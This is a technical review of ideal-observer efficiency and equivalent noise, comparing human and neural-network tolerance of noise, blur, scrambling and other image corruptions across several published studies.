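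Plain template matching is no longer ideal when neighbouring pixels share some of their noise. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* gives the ideal observer's weights for this case as $w=\Sigma^{-1}s$, where $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance matrix and $s$ is the signal. Suppose the signal falls on one pixel, whose noise has a correlation of 0.9 with its neighbour's. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.9, so the observer subtracts most of the neighbour's value, which cancels most of the shared noise. This gives a d′ 2.3 times as high as using the first pixel alone.

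### Efficiency

Efficiency is the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by the actual observer's, $\eta=E_{\text{ideal}}/E$, so the units cancel. Energy is proportional to the square of contrast, so a person who needs three times the ideal observer's contrast has an efficiency of 1/9, or 11%. *Sensitivity to Information Conveyed by Horizontal Contours is Correlated with Face Identification* defines efficiency equivalently, as the squared ratio of contrast thresholds.

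Tasks with similar human thresholds can differ greatly in efficiency, because efficiency also depends on the ideal observer's threshold. In *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, people identified one of ten short words, either printed in visual noise or spoken in audio noise. Their threshold signal-to-noise ratios were almost the same, −8.0 decibels for print and −8.2 for speech. The ideal observer needed far less signal, particularly for speech, so human efficiency was 3.4% for the printed words and 0.2% for the spoken ones.

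### Equivalent noise

People need some contrast to recognise a letter even when the experimenter adds no noise at all. Photons arrive at the eye at random, and neurons also vary in how they respond. Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, recommend measuring two thresholds in order to separate this internal noise from inefficiency, one on a blank background ($E_0$) and one in strong white noise ($E$). Threshold energy rises in a straight line with the density of the added noise:

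$$E=\frac{k}{\eta}\,(N+N_{\text{eq}}).$$

Here $k$ is the ideal observer's threshold energy per unit of noise. $N_{\text{eq}}$, the equivalent noise, is the amount of noise in the image that would have the same effect as the observer's own. If we extend the line to the left, it reaches zero energy at $N=-N_{\text{eq}}$. Two thresholds are enough to fix the line, which gives

$$N_{\text{eq}}=\frac{E_0}{E-E_0}\,N,\qquad \eta=\frac{E_{\text{ideal}}}{E-E_0}.$$

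This version of efficiency counts only the extra energy needed because of the added noise. It is practically the same as $E_{\text{ideal}}/E$ when the noise raises the threshold energy at least fourfold.

In the following invented example, Ana and Ben have the same threshold without noise, but for different reasons.

| Observer | Threshold energy, no added noise | Threshold energy at N = 10 | Equivalent noise | Efficiency |
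|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Ana | 2 | 12 | 2 | 10% |
| Ben | 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% |

Ben has twice as much internal noise as Ana but makes better use of what he sees.

The main argument for splitting thresholds into efficiency and equivalent noise is that each part stays constant in conditions where the threshold changes a lot. For letters between 0.1 and 60 degrees high, Pelli and Farell report that threshold energy without noise varied about 10,000-fold, while efficiency varied only fivefold and peaked near 10%. Efficiency was the same whether people saw the letter for 60 milliseconds or four seconds. Equivalent noise was about the same for noticing a letter as for identifying it, though efficiency was ten times lower for noticing.

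The method assumes that noise in the image affects the observer in the same way as internal noise, and that the visual system transmits both linearly. Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016) examine these assumptions in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* For example, added noise can suppress the response to the letter as well as make that response more variable, which would raise the threshold for a reason the equation leaves out.

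### Does a network have internal noise?

A standard trained network can have an equivalent noise even though it has no internal noise. *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020) tested people and a network at several noise levels and found that weak noise had little effect on either. From the level at which noise started to matter, the paper estimates an equivalent noise, expressed as the standard deviation of noise added to the image, of about 0.04 for one person and perhaps 0.5 for the network. If equivalent noise were taken as a measure of internal noise, the network would have about twelve times as much as the person, although it has none and tolerated far more added noise.

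So in a network, the equivalent noise only summarizes the curve. Below that noise level, other causes of error dominate, such as features that don't separate two categories even in clean images.

Researchers can also put real noise inside a network. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) added random fluctuations to the 3,380 units after the convolution stage of trained networks, and found that the amount that reached the output depended on the type of noise and the trained connections. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) reports similar experiments on networks that read handwritten digits, varying the number of layers and the layer where the noise enters. Because the experimenters chose the size and location of the noise, it isn't evidence about noise in the brain.

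### Where a trained network reaches the ideal

An ideal observer needs a formula for the probability of each image, and nobody has one for photographs of dogs. The alternative is to train a network on the task and use it as the reference. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) calls such networks "approximate ideal observers", but warns that they are not guaranteed to be optimal and that people outperform them on many tasks. On those tasks, a person's efficiency relative to the network would exceed 100%, which is impossible with a true ideal observer.

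Reith and Wandell measured how closely a network can approximate the ideal observer, using patterns for which they could calculate the ideal. Their ResNet-18 had to detect the patterns in simulated photon noise, and they compared its contrast sensitivity (1 divided by the threshold contrast) with the ideal observer's. The last column below gives approximate efficiencies, which are the squared ratios of the network's sensitivity to the ideal observer's.

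| Pattern | ResNet-18 sensitivity, % of ideal | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Striped gratings | 97 | 94% |
| Faces | 94 | 89% |
| Regular, repeating textures | 82 | 67% |
| Irregular textures | about 33 | about 11% |
| Grating with its pixels shuffled | about 30 | about 9% |

The network also came close to the ideal for disks of all sizes and for a small striped patch that could appear in any of 16 positions. For irregular textures, the paper gives the shortfall as threefold in one passage and 2.5-fold in another, so the figures in that row are rough.

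Reith and Wandell moved the pixels of a grating to random positions and kept that arrangement throughout the experiment. The ideal observer did as well as before, because it adds up evidence from separate pixels and their order doesn't matter. A linear support vector machine, a much simpler learning method with one weight per pixel, learned the shuffled pattern and outperformed the ResNet on it. They attribute the ResNet's poorer performance to convolution, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. Such filters suit patterns whose parts repeat or form a coherent whole, and a shuffled grating has neither property.

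The ResNet also needed at least 100,000 example images to match the ideal observer on gratings. The paper's test of training-set size used only gratings, so more examples might still narrow the gap for irregular textures. VGG-16 and AlexNet reached only about half the ideal sensitivity for a collage of faces. Using one of these networks as the reference would therefore overestimate human efficiency, and by different amounts for different patterns.

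### Scrambled letters

Zhu and Baldwin (2026), in *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, used networks in this way to compare three kinds of degradation measured in different units. Twenty people saw one of four letters (o, m, d or z) for a quarter of a second, with one eye at a time, and said which it was. Zhu and Baldwin filtered the letters to keep the range of detail people mostly use to read them, about three cycles of light and dark per letter. They built each letter from thousands of wavelets, which are small striped patches, each with a position and an orientation.

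In the bandpass-noise condition, the experimenters added noise in the same range of detail to an intact letter. In "cortical scrambling", they shifted each wavelet by a random distance but kept its orientation. In "subcortical scrambling", they kept the wavelets in place but shifted the small round subunits that make up each one, which smeared its orientation. The two scrambling conditions are named after the stages of the visual system where such shifts might happen. The threshold was the amount of noise or scrambling at which people were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Noise thresholds are given as contrast relative to the letter's, and scrambling thresholds as the standard deviation of the shifts in degrees.

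Nobody has worked out the ideal observer for scrambled letters, so Zhu and Baldwin generated 100 random network designs for each condition, kept the best twenty and trained them fully. They also retrained four networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S. They defined relative efficiency as the human threshold divided by the network's, and removed two people as outliers.

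| Measure | Bandpass noise | Cortical scrambling | Subcortical scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human threshold, % of average network's | 51 | 13 | 9 |
| Human threshold, % of best network's | 29 | 10 | 7 |
| Share of wavelets at which networks fall to human level | 4% | about 4% | 18% |

The comparison with the best network is more informative. No network can beat the true ideal observer, so apart from measurement error the ideal threshold is at least as high as the best network's, and the true ratio is at most 29%, 10% and 7%. Because all the networks fall short of the ideal, averaging in the weaker ones makes people look more efficient. This counts against Zhu and Baldwin's argument that averaging over many designs brings the estimate closer to the truth.

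It is unclear how close the best networks came to the ideal. For bandpass noise, the paper reports no significant difference between the twenty custom networks and template matching (p = 0.19). The reported statistics are consistent with a test of one template-matching threshold against twenty network thresholds, which can't give a p-value below 2/21, or about 0.10, however large the difference. Bandpass noise is also correlated between pixels, so plain template matching may not be exactly ideal for it. Each training set had only 1,200 images, and 70% of those were used for the training itself. The ResNet-18 needed far more for gratings. The tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't prove that the networks fell short of the ideal, but it makes a shortfall under scrambling plausible.

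Networks trained on one condition did worse on the others. For example, networks trained on cortical scrambling did better on letters with cortical scrambling than networks trained on subcortical scrambling, and the reverse was true for letters with subcortical scrambling. Each reference observer was therefore trained for a single condition, while the same people did all three tasks. Training networks this way is right for estimating how much information the images contain, since an ideal observer also has the statistics of the noise built in, but it doesn't show how well a single network would do on all three conditions.

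### Contrast or energy

Zhu and Baldwin compare their 51% and 29% for bandpass noise with the 10% that Pelli and colleagues found for letters in white noise in 2006. They suggest their figures are higher because they used filtered letters, or because they used four letters rather than 26. But the 10% is a ratio of energies, while their figures are ratios of noise contrast. Squaring their figures converts them to ratios of noise power, so 51% becomes 26% and 29% becomes 8%.

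This is close to an efficiency in the usual sense, though Zhu and Baldwin fixed the letter and varied the noise. For a letter of fixed energy $E$, the straight-line equation gives

$$\eta=\frac{N_{\text{human}}+N_{\text{eq}}}{N_{\text{ideal}}},$$

where $N_{\text{human}}$ and $N_{\text{ideal}}$ are the noise densities at which each observer reaches threshold. The letters had four times each person's threshold contrast, or 16 times the threshold energy. By the same equation, the noise at threshold was then 15 times the person's equivalent noise. Including the equivalent noise raises the two figures by a fifteenth, to about 28% and 9%, if the straight line holds for bandpass noise. Against the best network, then, human efficiency is about what Pelli and colleagues found, and there may be nothing left to explain. The gap remains only against the average network.

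Squaring also affects the comparison between conditions. Relative to the best network, people score 29% for noise and 10% for cortical scrambling if we measure noise by contrast, but their score for noise drops to 8% if we measure it by power. So even though dividing by a reference cancels the units, the choice between contrast and power determines whether people score higher with noise or with scrambling.

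The comparison between the two kinds of scrambling is safer, because both thresholds are in degrees. In a separate experiment, five people adjusted one kind of scrambling until it looked as strong as the other. The matches followed $\sigma_{\text{sub}}=\sigma_{\text{cort}}^{0.9}$, where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the shifts. This rule converts the 13% for cortical scrambling to about 16%, which is still higher than the 9% for subcortical scrambling.

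### Why removing wavelets reverses the order

For their second measure, Zhu and Baldwin randomly removed wavelets from the letters shown to the networks until the networks' thresholds dropped to the human level. They call the share of wavelets that remained sampling efficiency. People's sampling efficiency was higher with subcortical scrambling (18%) than with cortical scrambling (about 4%), the opposite of the first result.

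The two measures can disagree because the second also depends on how steeply the networks' thresholds fall as wavelets are removed. As a rough model, a network's threshold can be treated as proportional to some power of the share of wavelets left. The exponent that fits the averages is then about 0.6 for cortical scrambling and 1.4 for subcortical. Removing half the wavelets would lower the threshold by about 36% under cortical scrambling and about 62% under subcortical. With subcortical scrambling, the networks fall to the human level after losing fewer wavelets, even though they start further above it.

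Zhu and Baldwin attribute the difference to redundancy. Under cortical scrambling every wavelet keeps its correct orientation, so many repeat the same information and a few are enough. Subcortical scrambling makes the orientations unreliable, so an observer has to combine more wavelets. In line with this, people found "o" and "z", which contain a wider mix of orientations, harder under subcortical than cortical scrambling, while "d" and "m" showed the opposite pattern.

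The stimuli complicate this explanation because, to save computing time, the experimenters used a single distorted wavelet for each orientation and phase (where the light and dark stripes fall within a patch) and repeated it throughout the letter. Averaging over more copies can't cancel a distortion they all share. Extra wavelets may instead have helped by filling in the letter's outline, since this scrambling doesn't change their positions.

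A high sampling efficiency is therefore not good evidence that people process subcortically scrambled letters well. Zhu and Baldwin say that removing wavelets is one of many ways to weaken a network and that they can't tie the measure to a mechanism in human vision. Matching the thresholds by removing wavelets also didn't make the networks err as people do. It brought their pattern of errors somewhat closer to the human one for subcortical scrambling, but not for cortical scrambling.

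## How much corruption people and networks tolerate

Because there is no ideal observer for natural photographs, studies compare people and networks directly on the same corrupted pictures. In 2017 and 2018, people tolerated more of nearly every corruption than networks did. By 2021, the best networks had overtaken people on most corruptions, but not on blur.

### The human lead in 2017 and 2018

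In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people recruited online to distinguish ten dog breeds in blurred or noisy photographs. They dropped one person who got 8% of the clean pictures right, and average accuracy on clean pictures was 92.9%. People did so well in early trials with noise of standard deviation 100 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255) that the experimenters raised the maximum to 200.

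The three networks, VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, were pretrained on ImageNet and given a new final layer to classify the ten breeds. People were more accurate than all three on both blurred and noisy photographs. Further training on blurred or noisy photographs improved the networks' accuracy, but it remained well below people's.

People had the advantage of unlimited viewing time (they took about six seconds for a typical clean picture) and example photographs of the breeds on screen. The order of testing probably helped them too. Each picture first appeared at its strongest corruption and came back at a weaker level only if the observer got it wrong. A right answer counted as right at all weaker levels. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would therefore score 10% at the strongest level, 19% at the next and 41% at the weakest of the five, while a network that gave the same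 breed every time would stay at 10%.

Dodge and Karam tested the networks the same way as people to keep the comparison fair, but under strong corruption the original networks labeled most pictures as the same one or two breeds, so they gained little from repeated guesses. The networks with further training were less biased in this way but still did much worse than people, so the procedure probably doesn't fully explain why people did better.

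In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues compared people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on twelve kinds of image change.

| Human lead in 2018 | Image changes |
|---|---|
| None | Greyscale; false colours |
| Small | Low contrast; power equalisation; phase noise |
| Larger | Uniform noise; low-pass filtering (blur); high-pass filtering; rotation; three eidolon distortions |

Power equalisation gives every photograph the same balance of coarse and fine detail. Phase noise shifts the wave patterns that make up an image, so edges no longer line up. High-pass filtering removes coarse shading and keeps fine detail. Eidolon distortions scramble the picture locally, over a distance the experimenter sets.

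Dodge and Karam gave people unlimited time to tell dog breeds apart, while the 2018 study asked them to identify broad categories at a glance. People beat ordinary networks on noise and blur in both studies, so the result probably didn't depend on the details of either experiment. Networks trained on the corruption itself beat people only in the 2018 study, perhaps because they trained on roughly 240,000 photographs, while Dodge and Karam had set aside only 250.

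### How the gap narrowed

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 52 networks and 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. Twelve of the 17 sets of images used the same image changes as the 2018 comparison. The other five were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled to look like paintings, and "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

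The table gives average accuracy over all 17 sets for some of the networks.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | 1 million | 70.6% |
| ResNet-50, large training set | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 1 million | 58.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4% |

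Noisy Student, which learned partly from labels generated by another network, beat people by a wide margin. ViT-L, a vision transformer, divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. The version trained on 14 million images also beat people. CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, came close to human accuracy.

Most of the top networks had large training sets. ResNet-50 gained about 12 percentage points when it was trained on 940 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million. But the number of images doesn't fully explain the ranking. Noisy Student did much better than networks trained on three times as many images, and a version of ViT-L that the paper lists as trained on ImageNet alone did nearly as well.

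Other changes to training helped less. Most networks that learned without labels were no more robust than ordinary ones. The exceptions were three versions of SimCLR, a method that trains on cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of photographs. Ordinary networks trained on similarly altered copies did just as well. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small image changes designed to cause errors, lowered average accuracy from 54.5% to 50.1% at its strongest setting.

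A network can be more accurate than people without matching them. Geirhos and colleagues also calculated the squared difference between each person's accuracy and each network's at each corruption strength, and averaged these over people, strengths and image sets. CLIP had the smallest average, 0.023, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 15 percentage points. Noisy Student was far more accurate than CLIP, but its average was 0.040, or about 20 points. CLIP is therefore the better model of how much corruption people tolerate, although an engineer would prefer Noisy Student for its accuracy.

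These scores leave out every condition in which people averaged below 20%, such as uniform noise with a width of 0.6 or 0.9. This may understate the lead of the best networks, since any objects they could still name at those strengths don't count. The 200 ms exposure may overstate that lead, since people might have done better with more time.

### Why blur remained an exception

People were still more robust than the networks on five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and low-pass filtered photographs. Of these, only low-pass filtering had adjustable strength, and Geirhos and colleagues don't explain why it belongs with the other four.

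One possible explanation is that the networks rely more on texture than people do. Sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings remove most of an object's surface texture, and cue-conflict pictures make it misleading, so an observer has to rely on shape. Blur removes fine texture such as fur but leaves the rough outline. People chose the shape in cue-conflict pictures more consistently than any of the networks did, which fits this explanation.

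Texture can't be the whole explanation, because strong uniform noise also hides fine texture, and the best networks had overtaken people on noise. Having seen some blur in training isn't enough either. SimCLR had trained on blurred copies, yet its clearest gains were on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. People also have a lifetime's experience of blur, but no experiment here separates the effect of that experience from the effect of how their vision works.

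Shen and colleagues found the same exception in 2024 with different networks and participants. Among the 14 corruptions they tested, people's remaining lead over the networks was largest for blur.

### Testing the whole range of corruption

The 2021 scores are averages over a few fixed strengths. Shen and colleagues instead drew strengths at random from the whole range and sorted the images by visual loss, on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier. Sorting by strength alone can mislead because the same strength affects photographs differently. For example, extra brightness can wash out a bright picture but make a dark one clearer.

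They then fitted a smooth accuracy curve for people, $s_h(v)$, and one for each of 21 networks, $s_m(v)$, where $v$ is the visual loss. Two scores compare the curves. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how much of human performance the network reproduces:

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\,s_h(v)-s_m(v)\big)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_h(v)\,dv}.$$

It equals 1 if the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of loss. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures the network's lead wherever it has one:

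$$\mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\,s_m(v)-s_h(v)\big)\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_m(v)\,dv}.$$

Suppose people are 90% correct up to a loss of 0.8 and 30% correct beyond it, while a network is 80% correct up to 0.8 and 70% correct beyond it. Both average 78%, but the network has an HMRI of about 0.90 and an MRSI of about 0.10, because people are more accurate on mild corruption and the network is more accurate on severe corruption.

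A standard ResNet-50 averaged 53% accuracy on median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Its HMRI of 0.64 and MRSI of 0 together imply that people averaged about 84%. On frost, the network averaged 43%, and the same calculation gives about 81% for people.

The best networks came much closer to people. On Gaussian noise, DINOv2-giant and DeiT-B (both vision transformers) and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L were more accurate than people once the loss exceeded about 0.85. None of the 21 networks reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy on this noise, so each network was still less accurate than people at some levels of loss.

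Tests at fixed severities can miss such crossings. On uniform noise, DeiT-B was more accurate than the smaller DeiT-S up to a loss of about 0.8, but its accuracy then fell rapidly to well below that of DeiT-S. A test with no images beyond 0.8 would miss this collapse, while a test with only severe noise would rank DeiT-S higher.

Shen and colleagues conclude that no network fully matches human accuracy over the whole range. The evidence for this is weaker where the gap is small, because random error in the curves biases both scores. If a network's true accuracy were identical to people's, the two measured curves would still cross at some points. Each dip below the human curve would lower the HMRI, and rises above it would not offset the loss. A network would therefore usually need to be somewhat better than people to score exactly 1. This bias doesn't explain a gap as large as the ResNet-50's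 on blur.

### Corruptions that are rare on the web

Networks trained on web images may already have seen the test corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP had probably seen many greyscale and low-contrast pictures but few of the stranger distortions. To examine this, Li and colleagues compared LAION, a large collection of web images, with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

A search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions easily found similar pictures. Recent networks had similarly high scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores varied widely on LAION-C. FID, a measure of the distance between image collections, was computed from features that a CLIP network extracts. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

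The search shows that exposure was possible, but not how much exposure improved the scores. The accuracy comparison is harder to interpret because a corruption can be difficult without being unfamiliar. The FID comparison avoids that problem but depends on what CLIP's features capture. Given these results, good performance on noise or blur isn't safe evidence that a web-trained network can handle an unseen corruption. Exposure doesn't guarantee success either, since blurred pictures are common online and blur is the corruption on which such networks still did worse than people.

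The six LAION-C distortions each come in five strengths:

- *Mosaic*, the tile replacement mentioned earlier, uses tiles that grow from 4 to 28 pixels across.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels out of alignment.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the image as short coloured line segments, which become coarser.
- *Geometric shapes* covers the image with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures. They hide about 62% of the object at the mildest level and 93% at the strongest.
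- *Stickers* pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs, hiding about 66% to 92% of the object.
- *Luminance checkerboard* divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and makes neighbouring squares much brighter or darker.

Nineteen students took part in the human experiment. After each 2.5-second exposure, they had two seconds to choose a category. Practice trials used other distortions so that people couldn't learn the test distortions in advance. Each student completed 600 trials, 300 with one distortion and 300 with another, so only about six people saw each distortion.

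The table gives percent correct, averaged over the five strengths. The best network differs between rows.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

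The best person and the best network were close on the first three distortions. With 300 trials, a person's score has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the differences on glitched images and vertical lines could be due to chance. The human lead on mosaics is only a little larger than that error, and choosing the best of about six people tends to exaggerate the top score. However, people beat every network on the strongest vertical lines.

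On the other three distortions, the best network was ahead by 18 to 41 points. One network, EVA02-L, beat the average person on all six. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, an older type of network, averaged only 19.9%, against 47.0% for the average person.

The networks may not have recognised the hidden objects themselves. When stickers cover 90% of a boat, the water around it may be enough for a network to label the image "boat". Li and colleagues think some networks used such background clues. If so, the networks' high scores on stickers partly reflect learned associations between objects and their usual surroundings. This explanation applies less to the checkerboard, which changes the brightness of the object without covering it.

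The size of the lead on geometric shapes is also uncertain. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.4% for a large vision transformer, ViT-H, but the accuracies it lists for that model at the five corruption strengths average about 12%. The figures for stickers are also inconsistent. The lead on geometric shapes is probably real, because several other networks scored well above people, but the checkerboard result is more reliable.

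The images contained more useful information than most observers used. After training on the six distortions, ViT-H improved from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. An ideal observer would do at least as well as the trained network, so the best human observers scored well below what was possible.

The results from LAION-C and the continuous test are compatible. Li and colleagues included the powerful EVA networks, which were not among the 21 networks that Shen and colleagues tested, and none of the six LAION-C distortions is ordinary blur. Li and colleagues also compared averages over five distortion strengths, so a network could beat people overall while losing to them at some strengths.

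### Multimodal models

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024 that accept both text and images. For each picture, the models had to choose one of 16 categories from a list with examples. Across the six distortions, GPT-4o averaged 54.1% accuracy and Gemini 50.2%. The highest human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%. Both models beat the best person on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, but did worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched images.

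As of October 2026, no published study seems to compare newer multimodal models with people on LAION-C or the 2021 image sets. Recent work on corrupted images mostly measures something else. *BRUCE* (2026), for example, tests Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and five other models on chemistry and mathematics questions as the images get worse. A model may answer these questions wrongly because of faulty reasoning, even if it interprets the image correctly.

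*DistortBench* (2026) asks people and 18 models to name the distortion in an image and its severity, so it tests how well they identify the corruption rather than the object in the image. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts corruptions like those in ImageNet-C to a range of multimodal tests. Such tests can rank models by robustness, but comparing models with people requires human answers to the same questions.

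### The same noise with a different task

How much noise an observer can tolerate also depends on what they have to recognise. Jeon, Parde and Tong (2024), in *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance*, showed people noisy photographs of ten celebrities for 200 ms and asked who each one was. They also gave the same images to a version of AlexNet trained to recognise faces, and compared the results with those from an earlier study of object recognition.

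The measure of noise was the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR), which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. A lower SSNR threshold therefore means the observer is more robust.

| Task | People's SSNR threshold | Networks' SSNR threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Objects | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Jeon and colleagues don't state which level of accuracy defines these thresholds. Within each task, people tolerated more noise than the network, and both tolerated more noise with faces than with objects. The network's threshold for faces was almost the same as people's threshold for objects, so someone who compared those two numbers could wrongly conclude that people and networks are equally robust.

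One possible reason for the difference between tasks is that face recognition relies more on coarse detail. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel partly cancels out over the larger areas that carry this detail. But the two tasks also used different photographs and networks trained on different data, so we can't tell from the thresholds how much each difference contributed.

An SSNR of 0.5 means equal parts signal and noise, while 0.26 means about 2.8 parts noise to one part signal. Relative to signal, people tolerated about 2.8 times as much noise as the networks when recognising objects, but only about 1.6 times as much when recognising faces. Jeon and colleagues describe the face network as highly similar to people. This is fair compared with the object networks, but a 1.6-fold difference is still substantial. AlexNet was among the least robust object-recognition networks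 in the 2021 comparison, so a newer network trained on faces might narrow the gap or overtake people.

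## Predicting the threshold for one noise from thresholds for others

An observer's threshold also depends on the kind of noise. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) reports thresholds at 50% correct for 20 people and eight networks in white noise and in phase-scrambled noise. Phase-scrambled noise has the frequency content of natural photographs, so its neighbouring pixels vary together, unlike those in white noise, and it looks like cloud. People tolerated white noise better, while seven of the eight networks tolerated phase-scrambled noise better.

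Each test picture was a weighted sum of a greyscale photograph $S$ and a noise image $N$:

$$T = wS + (1-w)N.$$

The weight $w$ is the SSNR, and $(1-w)/w$ is the amount of noise per unit of signal.

| Observers | SSNR threshold, white | SSNR threshold, phase-scrambled | Noise per unit of signal, white | Noise per unit of signal, phase-scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
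| Networks | 0.535 | 0.446 | 0.87 | 1.24 |

Per unit of signal, people tolerated 3.4 times as much white noise as the networks did, but only 1.8 times as much phase-scrambled noise.

Jang and colleagues did not match the power of the two noises, so the order within each row depends partly on the strengths they chose. Making the phase-scrambled noise 30% weaker would have reversed the order for people, and making it 50% stronger would have reversed it for the networks. The ratio of white to phase-scrambled tolerance is 1.34 for people and 0.70 for networks. Different noise strengths would change both ratios, but people's ratio would still be about 1.9 times the networks'.

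The networks' weakness in white noise is surprising, because white noise should be easier to remove. Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts its standard deviation to a quarter and leaves the coarse outline of an elephant intact, but barely reduces cloud-like, phase-scrambled noise. Jang and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to pool information over larger areas. Response bias may also have contributed. In white noise, the networks disproportionately chose "hare", "cat" and "couch" at an SSNR of 0.5, close to their threshold. In phase-scrambled noise, they showed a similar bias at 0.3 and below, well under their threshold, where they made many errors.

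### What noise training changed

Jang and colleagues then trained VGG-19, one of the eight networks, further on the 16 categories. Training at a single noise strength improved its accuracy in noise but lowered it on clean pictures. Mixing clean and noisy pictures solved this problem, and worked best when the noisy pictures had an SSNR of 0.2. At 0.1, the task was too hard and the network learned poorly.

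The final version was trained on clean pictures and on both types of noise, over SSNRs from 0.2 to 0.99. It beat all 20 people in both types of noise. It also tolerated white noise better than phase-scrambled noise, as people do, and it predicted people's thresholds for single images better than a copy trained only on clean pictures.

Training barely changed the first layer. The network became clearly more robust only from the fourth layer on, where successive layers now reduced the effect of white noise instead of amplifying it. In brain scans of eight people, activity in early visual areas distinguished objects better in white noise than in phase-scrambled noise. From the fourth layer on, the noise-trained network's responses matched the brain activity better than an ordinary network's did.

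Matching the human order is, alone, weak evidence that the trained network works as people do, because any observer that learns to average over neighbouring pixels gains more in white noise than in cloud-like noise. Thompson (2021), in *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, also points out that an experiment with two types of noise can provide little evidence about generalisation. To predict the threshold for a third noise, we need to know which components of a noise raise thresholds.

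### Critical band masking

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, each with its own spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the image. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout and high frequencies the fine detail. An octave is a doubling of frequency, for example from 14 to 28 cycles per image.

Critical band masking measures which frequencies in an image an observer relies on by adding noise to one band at a time. If noise at some frequency makes recognition harder, the observer was using that frequency or at least could not ignore it. Harvey Fletcher invented the method to study hearing, where noise masks a tone only if the two are close in pitch.

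In *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, Solomon and Pelli (1994) applied this approach to vision. They found that people identify letters of a given size through a single filter, or channel, with the same tuning as the filters used to detect striped gratings. According to *Discriminability Measures for Predicting Readability*, the filter passes roughly 1.5 to 6 cycles per letter. Letters contain useful information over a much wider range.

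One way to find the channel is to start with noise that contains only very low frequencies and raise the upper limit step by step. People need more contrast to identify the letter when the added noise falls inside the channel, but not when it falls outside. How steeply the required contrast rises at each frequency shows how strongly the channel passes that frequency.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used separate bands on photographs:

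1. They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from the usual 16 categories, turned them grey and cut their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white.
2. They filtered Gaussian noise into seven bands, each an octave wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image.
3. They added one band to each picture, at a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16 of the brightness range. Some pictures had no noise.
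4. For each band they found the noise level at which accuracy dropped to 50%. A low threshold means that noise in this band does a lot of harm.
5. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results. Its width at half height is the observer's bandwidth.

Fourteen people did the task online with unlimited viewing time. The 76 networks tested on the same pictures included convolutional networks, vision transformers, and networks trained adversarially or without labels.

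### How wide the channels are

People's channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred on about 40 cycles per image. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' channels as two to four times as wide, but the widths they report range from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves. The highest figure is doubtful because it comes from a network with strong adversarial training that an appendix lists as too inaccurate to test, having got fewer than half of the noise-free pictures right.

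The human figure is imprecise. The parameters of the human curve imply that people had a measurable threshold in only two bands, at 28 and 56 cycles per image, where a noise level of about 0.08 lowered their accuracy to 50%, and that even the strongest noise was too weak to do this in the other five bands. Many bell curves pass through two equal points and stay near zero elsewhere. For example, one with a width of 1.4 octaves would miss the data by only about an eighth of a doubling in noise level.

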